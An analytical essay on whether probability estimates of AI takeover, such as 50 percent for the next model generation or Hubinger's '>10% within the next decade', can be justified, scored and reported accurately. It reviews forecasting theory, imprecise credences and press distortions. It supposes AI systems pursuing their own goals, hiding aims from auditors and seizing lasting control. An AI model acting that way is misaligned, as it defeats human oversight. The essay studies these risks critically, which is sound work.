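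Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the final figure, but less clearly right about the probabilities behind it. Developers have measured how often current models break rules and how often monitoring catches them, and these frequencies are relevant to Misalignment and Attempt. There are no past cases of Success, however, and the final figure is no better grounded than the weakest of the four probabilities it combines.

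Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is attempts to use the number of calculations a brain performs to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the AI estimates don't address loss of control.

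Scientists can use a good theory to assess the risk of an event that has never happened. In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, physicists working on the bomb wondered whether an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it.

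Twelve years after that calculation, bomb designers got another one badly wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. So even a respectable calculation can rest on a wrong theory. If a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the theory is wrong and the true risk is 1 percent, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

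AI researchers have no theory of takeover as good as the nuclear physics of 1954. EleutherAI's model comes closest, but its most important input is a guess.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at FRI's 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind, and found that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons contained few calculations. Some thought AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who ran them, and others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

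Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the same conclusion from the spread. "Predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", she writes, as quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The software engineer Jake Gold complains in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a percentage sounds like an expert estimate although no field has a record of predicting such events. Where forecasters were answering the same question, a spread this wide proves that most of them are far from the right answer, but not that they are all equally far from it.

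### Why a good record may not help

People trust a weather forecaster's judgement without following her reasoning because they can check her record. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a track record can't justify the same trust in forecasts of AI takeover. One is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over to this one. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would give nobody a reason to believe the claim.

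Their other reason is mathematical. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. This hardly affects her score, because such events are a small share of her forecasts and almost never happen. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling the two forecasters apart. With the logarithmic score, which penalises surprise more heavily, it would still take around a hundred million.

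They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters who are unsure of their numbers good reason to choose higher ones, because anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

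This part of the essay is one-sided. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a note that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those out on the grounds that the people calling for restrictions bear the burden of proof. Who bears the burden of proof is not evidence about which way the estimates err. Where forecasts could be checked, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress. Choosing a higher number is also not always a distortion, since someone who gives equal weight to one in a million and 10 percent should bet as if the chance were about 5 percent.

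### Replies to the argument

A week after the essay appeared, Liron Shapira devoted an episode of his show, Doom Debates, to it. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But the two largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They deny that anyone has yet given this event a probability good enough to justify restricting other people's freedom. Bayes' rule cannot settle that question, because it is a rule for updating an estimate and does not supply the starting one.

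A better reply is that a government has to do something, and whatever it does implies a probability. Suppose a measure would remove a share f of the risk of takeover, at a cost C, and a takeover would do damage L. If p is the probability of takeover, the measure is worth its cost when

p × f × L > C

If a measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a takeover that would cause 100 units of losses, it is worthwhile when the probability of a takeover is above 2 percent. Ministers who reject the measure are acting as if the probability were lower, even if they refuse to discuss the number.

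For an unprecedented event, though, this reasoning gives only a limit, and the limit depends on f and L, which are also guesses. Ministers might also reject the measure for reasons unrelated to p, such as thinking they have no right to impose it. So the reply doesn't justify anyone's 10 or 50 percent, but it does make it hard for Narayanan and Kapoor to avoid probabilities altogether. They advise governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, a claim with no more past cases behind it than the claims they criticise. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

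Another common defence is that stating a number brings disagreements into the open. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports this, although they use it to argue that numbers don't communicate much, because people react to the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from theirs.

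This benefit doesn't require accurate numbers, so the lack of precedent doesn't rule it out, but it does require people to break the numbers down. Soares and the superforecasters learned more from finding that they differed by a factor of 19 on Disempowerment than they could have from comparing totals. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly recommends looking at the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-seeming figures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A government could likewise estimate the chance of takeover correctly but prepare for a different kind of takeover from the one that happens.

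Defenders also say that forecasters' judgement improves with training and scoring. It does for elections and wars, where forecasters learn the outcome within months, but they have no takeover outcomes to learn from. In FRI's tournament, accuracy on AI's short-term progress was not associated with any particular view of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour forecasting milestones, such as AI's effects on the labour market, provided the milestones are meaningful. They mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with them because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Doing well on such questions shows skill at predicting Ability, but not yet at predicting the other three conditions.

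### Why ignorance does not mean 50 percent

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the chances, as with dice, or measure them, as insurers do with fires, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has a valid way of grouping past instances and people must rely on their own estimates. His calculated, measured and estimated probabilities closely match Narayanan and Kapoor's three grounds. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, a newsletter essay by a political scientist, describes p(doom) figures as attempts to turn uncertainty into risk. The writer does not object to people stating them as long as everyone understands that they express confidence and are not odds like those in a lottery.

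The principle of indifference turns uncertainty into a number by treating all outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for a die, because the six faces are alike and everyone agrees on how many there are. It also works in a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, where a jewel is hidden in one of six plaster busts of Napoleon. AI takeover has no natural list of outcomes like this, and the probability depends on which list is used.

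| How someone divides the outcomes | Equally likely cases | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, or no takeover | 2 | 50 percent |
| Takeover that kills everyone, takeover with survivors, or no takeover | 3 | 67 percent |
| Takeover by the next generation, by the one after, by the third, or by none of them | 4 | 25 percent for the next generation |
| The first of Ability, Misalignment, Attempt and Success to fail, or takeover if none fails | 5 | 20 percent |
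| Every combination of those four conditions holding or failing | 16 | 6 percent |

The person using these lists has no knowledge to go on in any row, so if ignorance justified 50 percent, it would equally justify 6 or 67 percent.

Choosing a scale causes the same trouble as choosing a list. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, describes a 2022 chart of expert estimates for extinction by 2100. The estimates run from 0.1 to 100 percent and are spread about evenly if each tenfold step gets equal space. Suppose a reader treats the whole range as open and has no reason to prefer one scale over another. If she considers every percentage point equally likely, her average is 50 percent. If she considers every tenfold step equally likely, so that 0.1 to 1 percent gets as much weight as 10 to 100 percent, her average is about 14 percent.

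Anyone who gives 50 percent for the next generation therefore needs evidence for it, just as someone who gives 1 percent does.

### One number or a range

Someone with no good reason to choose 5 percent over 8 might prefer not to choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The orthodox view is that a credence is a single number, even if the person cannot easily say what it is. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that vague evidence calls for a vague credence. He represented a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence and assigns takeover a single probability. A person's credence in takeover could then be the whole range from 0.1 to 20 percent, with no best guess inside it.

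Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that such a person could turn down free money. A bet on an AI takeover could not be collected if the takeover happened, so a better example is a bet on whether a government will order a company to withdraw an AI model next year. Somebody tells the person in advance that they will be offered two bets on this, one after the other.

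| | If the order comes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone with a sharp credence will want at least one of these bets, because the first is attractive if her probability is below 60 percent and the second if it is above 40. Suppose instead that her credence is the range from 10 to 80 percent. On average, the first bet gains her $12.50 if the probability is 10 percent and loses her $5 if it is 80 percent. The second loses her $7.50 at 10 percent and gains her $10 at 80 percent. Since neither bet is favorable across her whole range, nothing seems to stop her from declining both, which gives up the $5 she would be sure to gain by taking both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have sharp credences.

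Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone with a range can make a sensible series of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule for doing so, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. A person who thinks ahead and follows this rule takes both bets, because together they are worth $5 at every point in her range, while declining both is worth nothing and taking only one could have a negative expected value. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), goes further and argues that people's intuitions about such sequences support ranges.

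A person whose probability is a range should not act on its midpoint. In a correction to his paper, Elga credits Moss with showing that someone who does this may not bet as any rational person with sharp probabilities would. Suppose a forecaster says she has no idea whether AI systems, a small group of people or elected governments will control the world in 2100, and gives each the range from 0 to 100 percent. The three midpoints are all 50 percent, so they add up to 150 percent. The same problem arises when someone says "fifty-fifty" to mean "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent."

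Ranges also have a drawback that matters more for AI than the lost $5. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects her best score only when she reports what she believes, as with the Brier and logarithmic scores for single numbers. A range also responds to evidence less usefully. An incident with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a range of 1 to 20 percent to roughly 3 to 43 percent, which is both higher and wider. No amount of such evidence moves a range of 0 to 100 percent.

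The choice between a number and a range matters less for the next-generation claim than the philosophical dispute suggests, because even a range as wide as 0.1 to 20 percent excludes 50 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can justify a single figure, but that wouldn't mean every figure is equally unjustified.

### Scoring a claim about the next generation

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about track records concern small probabilities and distant dates. A 50 percent chance for the next generation is neither small nor distant. Three major generations without a takeover would favour a rate of 1 percent over a rate of 50 percent by

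(0.99 / 0.5)³

or about 8 to 1. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally plausible would by then give the 50 percent rate about an 11 percent chance of being right. At 13 months per generation, this takes a little over three years.

The same test becomes hopeless as the rival estimate gets smaller.

| Estimate per generation, compared with 1 percent | Generations without a takeover before the evidence favours 1 percent by about 8 to 1 | Time at 13 months each |
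|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 | 3 years |
| 25 percent | 7 or 8 | 8 years |
| 10 percent | 22 | 24 years |
| 5 percent | 50 | 55 years |
| 2 percent | 205 | over 220 years |

Distinguishing a 1 percent chance from a one-in-a-million chance would also take more than 200 generations. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore sound for the estimates most researchers give, but weak for the 50 percent estimate. All of this assumes that each forecaster gives the same probability for every generation and that people would notice a takeover. Someone who expects the danger to arrive suddenly, with the first model able to do most AI research, could see three generations pass without a takeover and keep the same estimate for the fourth.

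A less familiar limit of scoring forecasts is that someone has to survive to do it. If a takeover killed everyone, nobody could record that the forecaster who said 50 percent had been closer. Any human who checks the record will find that extinction has not happened, whether the risk was high or low. Harford makes the same point when he says that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" for predictions of everyone's death.

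People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. On the strictest view, an observation that every possible observer was bound to make supports neither side, so if a takeover always ends in extinction, the ratio of 8 to 1 falls to 1 to 1. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story suggests otherwise. A prisoner who finds himself alive after dozens of marksmen have fired could not have found himself dead, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people who have come through several generations of AI unharmed have some reason to think the danger was smaller than they feared.

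The strict view matters less for takeover than for extinction, because many takeovers would leave people alive to see them. Suppose one takeover in five kills everyone. If the chance of takeover was 50 percent per generation, someone alive after three generations would have a 15 percent chance of being in a world without a takeover. If it was 1 percent, they would have a 98 percent chance. Seeing no takeover would therefore still favor the 1 percent figure by about 6 to 1.

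Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting harms that people would survive to measure. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters predict losses from AI that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Forecasts of the smaller losses will build a track record much sooner. How far that record applies to takeover depends on whether takeover is a bigger version of the same failures, as Christiano thinks, or a different kind of event.

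### Whether the figure changes what to do

Some people think the exact figure hardly matters. Yoshua Bengio, who helped found deep learning, says catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1 percent chance is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A reader replying to Hanania's essay thought that chances of 2 and 17 percent call for much the same policy, because in either case the aim should be to cut the risk many times over.

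The rule that compares p × f × L with C shows when this is right. The costs and effects below are invented.

| Measure | Cost, as a share of the damage from a takeover | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before every release | 0.001 percent | 10 percent | 0.01 percent |
| A one-year pause | 0.3 percent | 20 percent | 1.5 percent |
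| A lasting ban on more capable models | 20 percent | 80 percent | 25 percent |

With these inputs, 2 and 17 percent do lead to the same decisions, to test and to pause. At 1 percent only testing is worthwhile, and at 50 percent the ban is worthwhile too. Deciding on measures with small downsides therefore doesn't require settling whether Christiano or the superforecasters are right, but the decision on a ban depends on whether the probability is 10 or 50 percent.

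Bengio could answer that the table understates the damage. Doubling L halves every threshold, and the pause is then worth taking at 1 percent. But some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent and conclude that L has no upper limit. The thresholds then fall to zero, and any sacrifice becomes acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Homeland Security News Wire likewise warns that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. An unlimited L doesn't help anyone choose, either, because a ban might also lead to extinction by some unlikely route, and both options would then have an infinite expected loss.

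Taken literally, a 1 percent limit also rules out every available policy, without helping anyone choose among them, if they all leave humanity's risk above 1 percent. The forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

Critics of using such estimates worry that unfounded numbers lead to burdensome policy. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan defined a government measure as extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They argued that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They were writing mainly about misuse, and they doubted that limits on the spread of AI would last, since rivals can catch up within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

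In the table's terms, that is a claim about f. If a ban only moved development to less careful developers, f would be negative and no value of p could justify the ban. The disagreement over f may be deeper than the one over p. People should oppose a measure that makes takeover likelier even if they put the chance of takeover at 50 percent, and support a measure that works and has few drawbacks even if they put it at 1 percent.

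Kapoor and Narayanan accept calculations of this kind for other catastrophes. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they cite a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. They think governments were foolish not to pay. They also think Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet deserves study. For existential risk, however, they recommend only measures that would help whatever the true probability is.

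That advice fits the rule of doing only what every member of the committee supports. Sahlin and Weirich defend a different rule, which is to judge options by their worst result. Both the pause and doing nothing turn out worst when the risk is highest, so someone who follows this rule acts on the top of her range. With a range of 0.1 to 20 percent and the invented figures above, the first rule supports testing, while the second also supports the pause. Two governments with the same range could therefore adopt different policies.

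A single probability also leaves out whether people respond to the danger. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay compared takeover with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, people would probably deflect it, so the chance of being hit is small, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. A forecaster can calculate the asteroid risk with no human response, but she has no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Some low estimates may also already assume that governments will step in. A government deciding on a measure needs to estimate the risk both with and without it. Christiano's coin-flip estimate for the fastest path of development is closer to the risk without the measure than an unconditional p(doom) is, but he gave no number for the risk under realistic policy responses.

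## How one estimate travelled through the news in September 2026

Most people who hear an estimate of AI risk, including ministers, hear it from a journalist. Evan Hubinger's estimate of September 2026 is easy to trace because he gave it in two short posts on X and many outlets reported it within two days.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He did not give a probability. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

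Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. He put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", which he said was happening faster than the company had thought. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years".

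The three colleagues had given the same number for three different periods. Coxon's decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, while Hubinger's ends in September 2036.

Hubinger's figure is far below 50 percent for the next model generation. At a constant rate, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years comes to 1 − 0.9^(13/120), or about 1.1 percent, for a 13-month generation. If only one takeover in five killed everyone, and extinction came only through takeover, the chance of a takeover would be 50 percent over the decade and about 7 percent per generation. These figures could be higher, because Hubinger said more than 10 percent. But his follow-up implies that the rate is not constant, and that most of the danger would come from whichever generation begins to improve itself.

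### What the reports kept and changed

Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gave the fullest text of both posts but dated Coxon's thread to the Sunday. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* also reported both. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* added that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the first post accurately but left out the follow-up.

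Other outlets changed details of the estimate, mostly in a headline or summary. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed the figure to "researchers" and changed the period to "this decade", but the article reported it correctly further down. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon and gave the wrong period, but the article corrected both. The subheading of Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade* combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's percentage. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar changed Hubinger's "I" to "we", and the presenter then seemed to attribute the 10 percent to Coxon.

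| Report | Period | Who gave the figure | Low risk from present models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business | Next decade | Hubinger | Included |
| PinkNews | Next decade | Hubinger | Included |
| Financial Express | Next decade | Hubinger, personally | Included |
| CBS News | Next decade | Hubinger | Left out |
| L.A. Times | "This decade" in the summary, next decade in the text | "Researchers", then Hubinger | Left out |
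| Chen | "By 2030" in the headline, next decade in the text | Coxon, then Hubinger | Left out |
| Gamereactor | End of the decade | Hubinger | Included |
| PBS News Hour | Within a decade | "One of their top scientists", then apparently Coxon | Left out, though both speakers said the worry was about future systems |

All eight kept the outcome, human extinction, probably because "kill all humans" leaves little room for interpretation. The period was easier to get wrong, since both men had used the word "decade". Reading that as the end of 2030 changes the estimate substantially. A 10 percent chance by then would, at a constant rate, become about 22 percent over the full ten years. Hubinger's own minimum, spread evenly over the ten years, comes to only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the period in its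 headline with "soon", which is too vague to check. The India.com headline *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?* converted the decade to a date correctly.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" from Hubinger's figure, which turns a minimum into an estimate. Someone who thought the chance was one in three could truthfully write ">10%". The article's summary also gave the risk as one "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached, and adding it suggests that his overall estimate was lower. An Axios explainer weakened the claim much more, to a "non-zero chance", which almost anyone would accept.

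In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, treated one Anthropic employee's forecast as a threat by the company.

The follow-up matters more than any of these details for a claim about the next generation, because only it distinguishes between models. A reader who misses it could easily suppose that Hubinger meant the version of Claude on sale that week. Almost at once, the British politician Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported.

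### Hinton's "not an unreasonable estimate"

That week BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his answer: "Nobody knows how to estimate it," but 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate."

The two halves of Hinton's answer are compatible. If nobody knows how to estimate something, the evidence leaves many numbers open, which can include 3, 10 and 30 percent. Hinton was saying that he could not rule out 10 percent, which is much weaker than saying he had estimated it himself. He was also probably responding to a number already in the news, so his answer should not count as a second, independent estimate. IBTimes Australia nevertheless lists "Hinton's 10%" beside Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range for civilizational catastrophe and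 Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and calls them different numbers on "the same claim".

The press had already attached Hinton's earlier range to two different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune quotes, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over". Axios reported the same range in September as his estimate of the chance of human extinction. He may have used it for extinction on another occasion, but readers cannot tell from the number alone which outcome he meant.

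### The condition on Christiano's figure

Christiano's 50 percent estimate in November was conditional on building AI as fast and as easily as possible. Wiblin, in his introduction to the lectures he published with Christiano, describes the condition as taking no "significant additional precautions". EconoTimes describes it as labs failing to take "proactive steps".

These similar wordings describe different futures. Going as fast as possible is an extreme case, while taking no significant extra precautions might be what happens if everybody carries on as now. Suppose a reader gives the first a 30 percent chance and the second a 70 percent chance. A 50 percent chance of takeover would then add 15 percentage points to her overall estimate under Christiano's wording and 35 under the looser wordings.

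Mowshowitz kept the speed condition but changed the outcome from a takeover to things ending "disastrously". Myle's *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* is the most careful of these accounts. It kept the condition, the words "something like" and Christiano's warning that he had no model or past cases to go on, but its headline combines Hinton's warning about people being killed with Christiano's about a takeover. Myle concedes that their definitions differ but thinks "the compression of their timelines is the news".

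### What people mean by "fifty-fifty"

An estimate of 50 percent can mislead even if a journalist copies it accurately, because "fifty-fifty" is also a figure of speech. When researchers ask people to give any probability from 0 to 100 percent, the answers often spike at 50. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of these people have no number in mind and are using the phrase to say that they don't know.

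Part of the evidence is that the spike at 50 is smaller when people see a numbered scale than when they fill in a blank. A considered estimate should hardly change with the layout of the question. In *What Number Is "Fifty–Fifty"?* (2002), Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues used this difference to work out how many 50s were surplus and spread them over other values. They applied the method to judgements by specialists in groundwater pollution, so they did not assume that experts avoid surplus 50s.

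In *Measuring Risk Perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman later asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether their answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Respondents who answered 50 percent were more likely to say they did not know than those who gave any other answer. People with less education and weaker number skills gave 50 more often, largely because they did not know the chances. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to respondents' age and illnesses, so they contained less information about the risk.

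That last result suggests testing anyone who gives a 50 percent chance of takeover by asking for the chance over a different period or under a different condition. Someone who means "I have no idea" will probably say fifty-fifty again. Christiano passes this test, since he gives about 10 percent for one year and more than that at full speed. It is harder to know what AI researchers meant when they answered 50 percent in the AI Impacts surveys, because respondents filled in an empty box, the format that produces the most surplus 50s.

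Listeners have trouble with probabilities too, including ones they hear every day. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30 percent of the days for which they give that forecast. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. Many people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan thought it would rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area. An AI takeover has no set of similar cases to refer to, so listeners have even less to help them work out what the percentage means.

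### Stating likelihood apart from confidence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to give governments probabilities for events that nobody can repeat. Both have rules that separate how likely the event is from how good the evidence is.

Confidence is useful because it describes how much new information could change a forecast, which the probability alone does not show. For example, one forecast might give a 50 percent chance that a tossed coin will land heads, and another a 50 percent chance that the first of two unknown chess players will beat the second in a game that cannot be drawn. Both forecasts justify the same bet. But learning that one of the players is a grandmaster would greatly change the second forecast, while almost nothing one could learn about an ordinary coin would change the first.

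The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. They rate confidence from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far it agrees. They express likelihood in words that have fixed numerical ranges. The US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which has its own set of words for likelihood. It also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

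| Probability | IPCC wording | Directive 203 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | About as likely as not (33 to 66 percent) | Roughly even chance (45 to 55 percent) |
| 15 percent | Unlikely (0 to 33 percent) | Very unlikely (5 to 20 percent) |
| 3 percent | Very unlikely (0 to 10 percent) | Almost no chance (1 to 5 percent) |

A study in 24 countries, published by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, found that people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intends. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numbers appeared beside them. On the IPCC's scale, Hubinger's ">10%" rules out "very unlikely" for extinction within a decade, but is consistent with every term for a higher probability, up to certainty.

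The directive also asks analysts to explain why they are uncertain and what would change their minds. Someone who believes that the next generation has a 50 percent chance of taking over, and who is writing in early December 2026, could meet that standard like this:

There is a roughly even chance (45 to 55 percent) that, by 31 December 2027, AI systems pursuing their own goals will have gained lasting control over what happens on Earth, assuming that companies develop more capable models as fast as they can. Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests on personal judgement, with no past cases and no tested forecasting model. The largest uncertainty is whether AI systems will do most AI research by themselves during 2027. The estimate should fall if they still need people to choose what to study, and rise if auditors find that models have been hiding aims of their own.

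The date replaces "the next generation", which has no fixed length. Rewriting the claim makes its weak points easier to find, though it adds no support. The writer now has to defend a range only ten points wide while admitting to little evidence, and can no longer use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know".

The IPCC generally gives a likelihood only for findings in which it has enough confidence, so it would probably not give one here. In its 2021 report, it addressed the collapse of ice sheets by stating that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100, under very high emissions, "cannot be ruled out", and it marked this as low confidence. A government can plan for such a rise without believing that anyone knows the odds. The same wording would suit an AI takeover by the end of 2027, although it would make a much less striking headline than "50 percent".

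A qualification can get lost when it is in a separate sentence from the number, as happened with Hubinger's estimate. His two posts together contained the event, the period, the speaker and the reason for the worry. The qualification about present models was in the second post, and four of the eight reports in the earlier table left it out. An analyst's statement of low confidence could be lost just as easily. A short statement for the public should therefore put the period and any condition in the same sentence as the number, where a journalist would have to cut them deliberately.

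### Whether such numbers are publicity

Many people doubted Hubinger's motives more than his arithmetic. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that people widely saw the post as either a blunder or a calculated use of fear to sell the company. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. David Sacks, who advises the US president on AI, argues that frightening claims help companies such as Anthropic raise money and win regulation that suits them, according to Ramkumar's summary on PBS.

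Coxon had expected this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He also wrote that executives and senior researchers speak carefully in public but express fear in private. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if fear raised the value of the whole industry. But forgoing his Anthropic shares makes it unlikely that he was trying to profit from AI stocks.

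Ramkumar offered Coxon's departure as an answer to Sacks. It is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but the 10 percent estimate came from Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. What Hubinger wrote is better evidence about his motives. He said publicly that the company has no plan for controlling its future product, which is unlikely to attract investors, and Hall herself said she would plead with them not to invest. He also played down the danger, and by implication the power, of the models that Anthropic was selling. Only his claim that self-improvement is happening faster than expected could please a shareholder, so it deserves the most suspicion. Outsiders can partly check it against the measurements in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

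Marketing also cannot explain why such numbers exist. Christiano gave similar numbers in 2023, and in December 2024 the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10 percent. Most of them had no listing to promote. At most, marketing might explain why Anthropic let an employee publish his estimate at such a delicate moment, but no public evidence shows that the company planned it. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

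The speakers' reply, that insiders understate their fears, is even harder to check. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that its writers had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and that these people sounded increasingly frightened. If they are typical, published figures may be lower than what insiders believe. But frightened employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and their fears may be mistaken.

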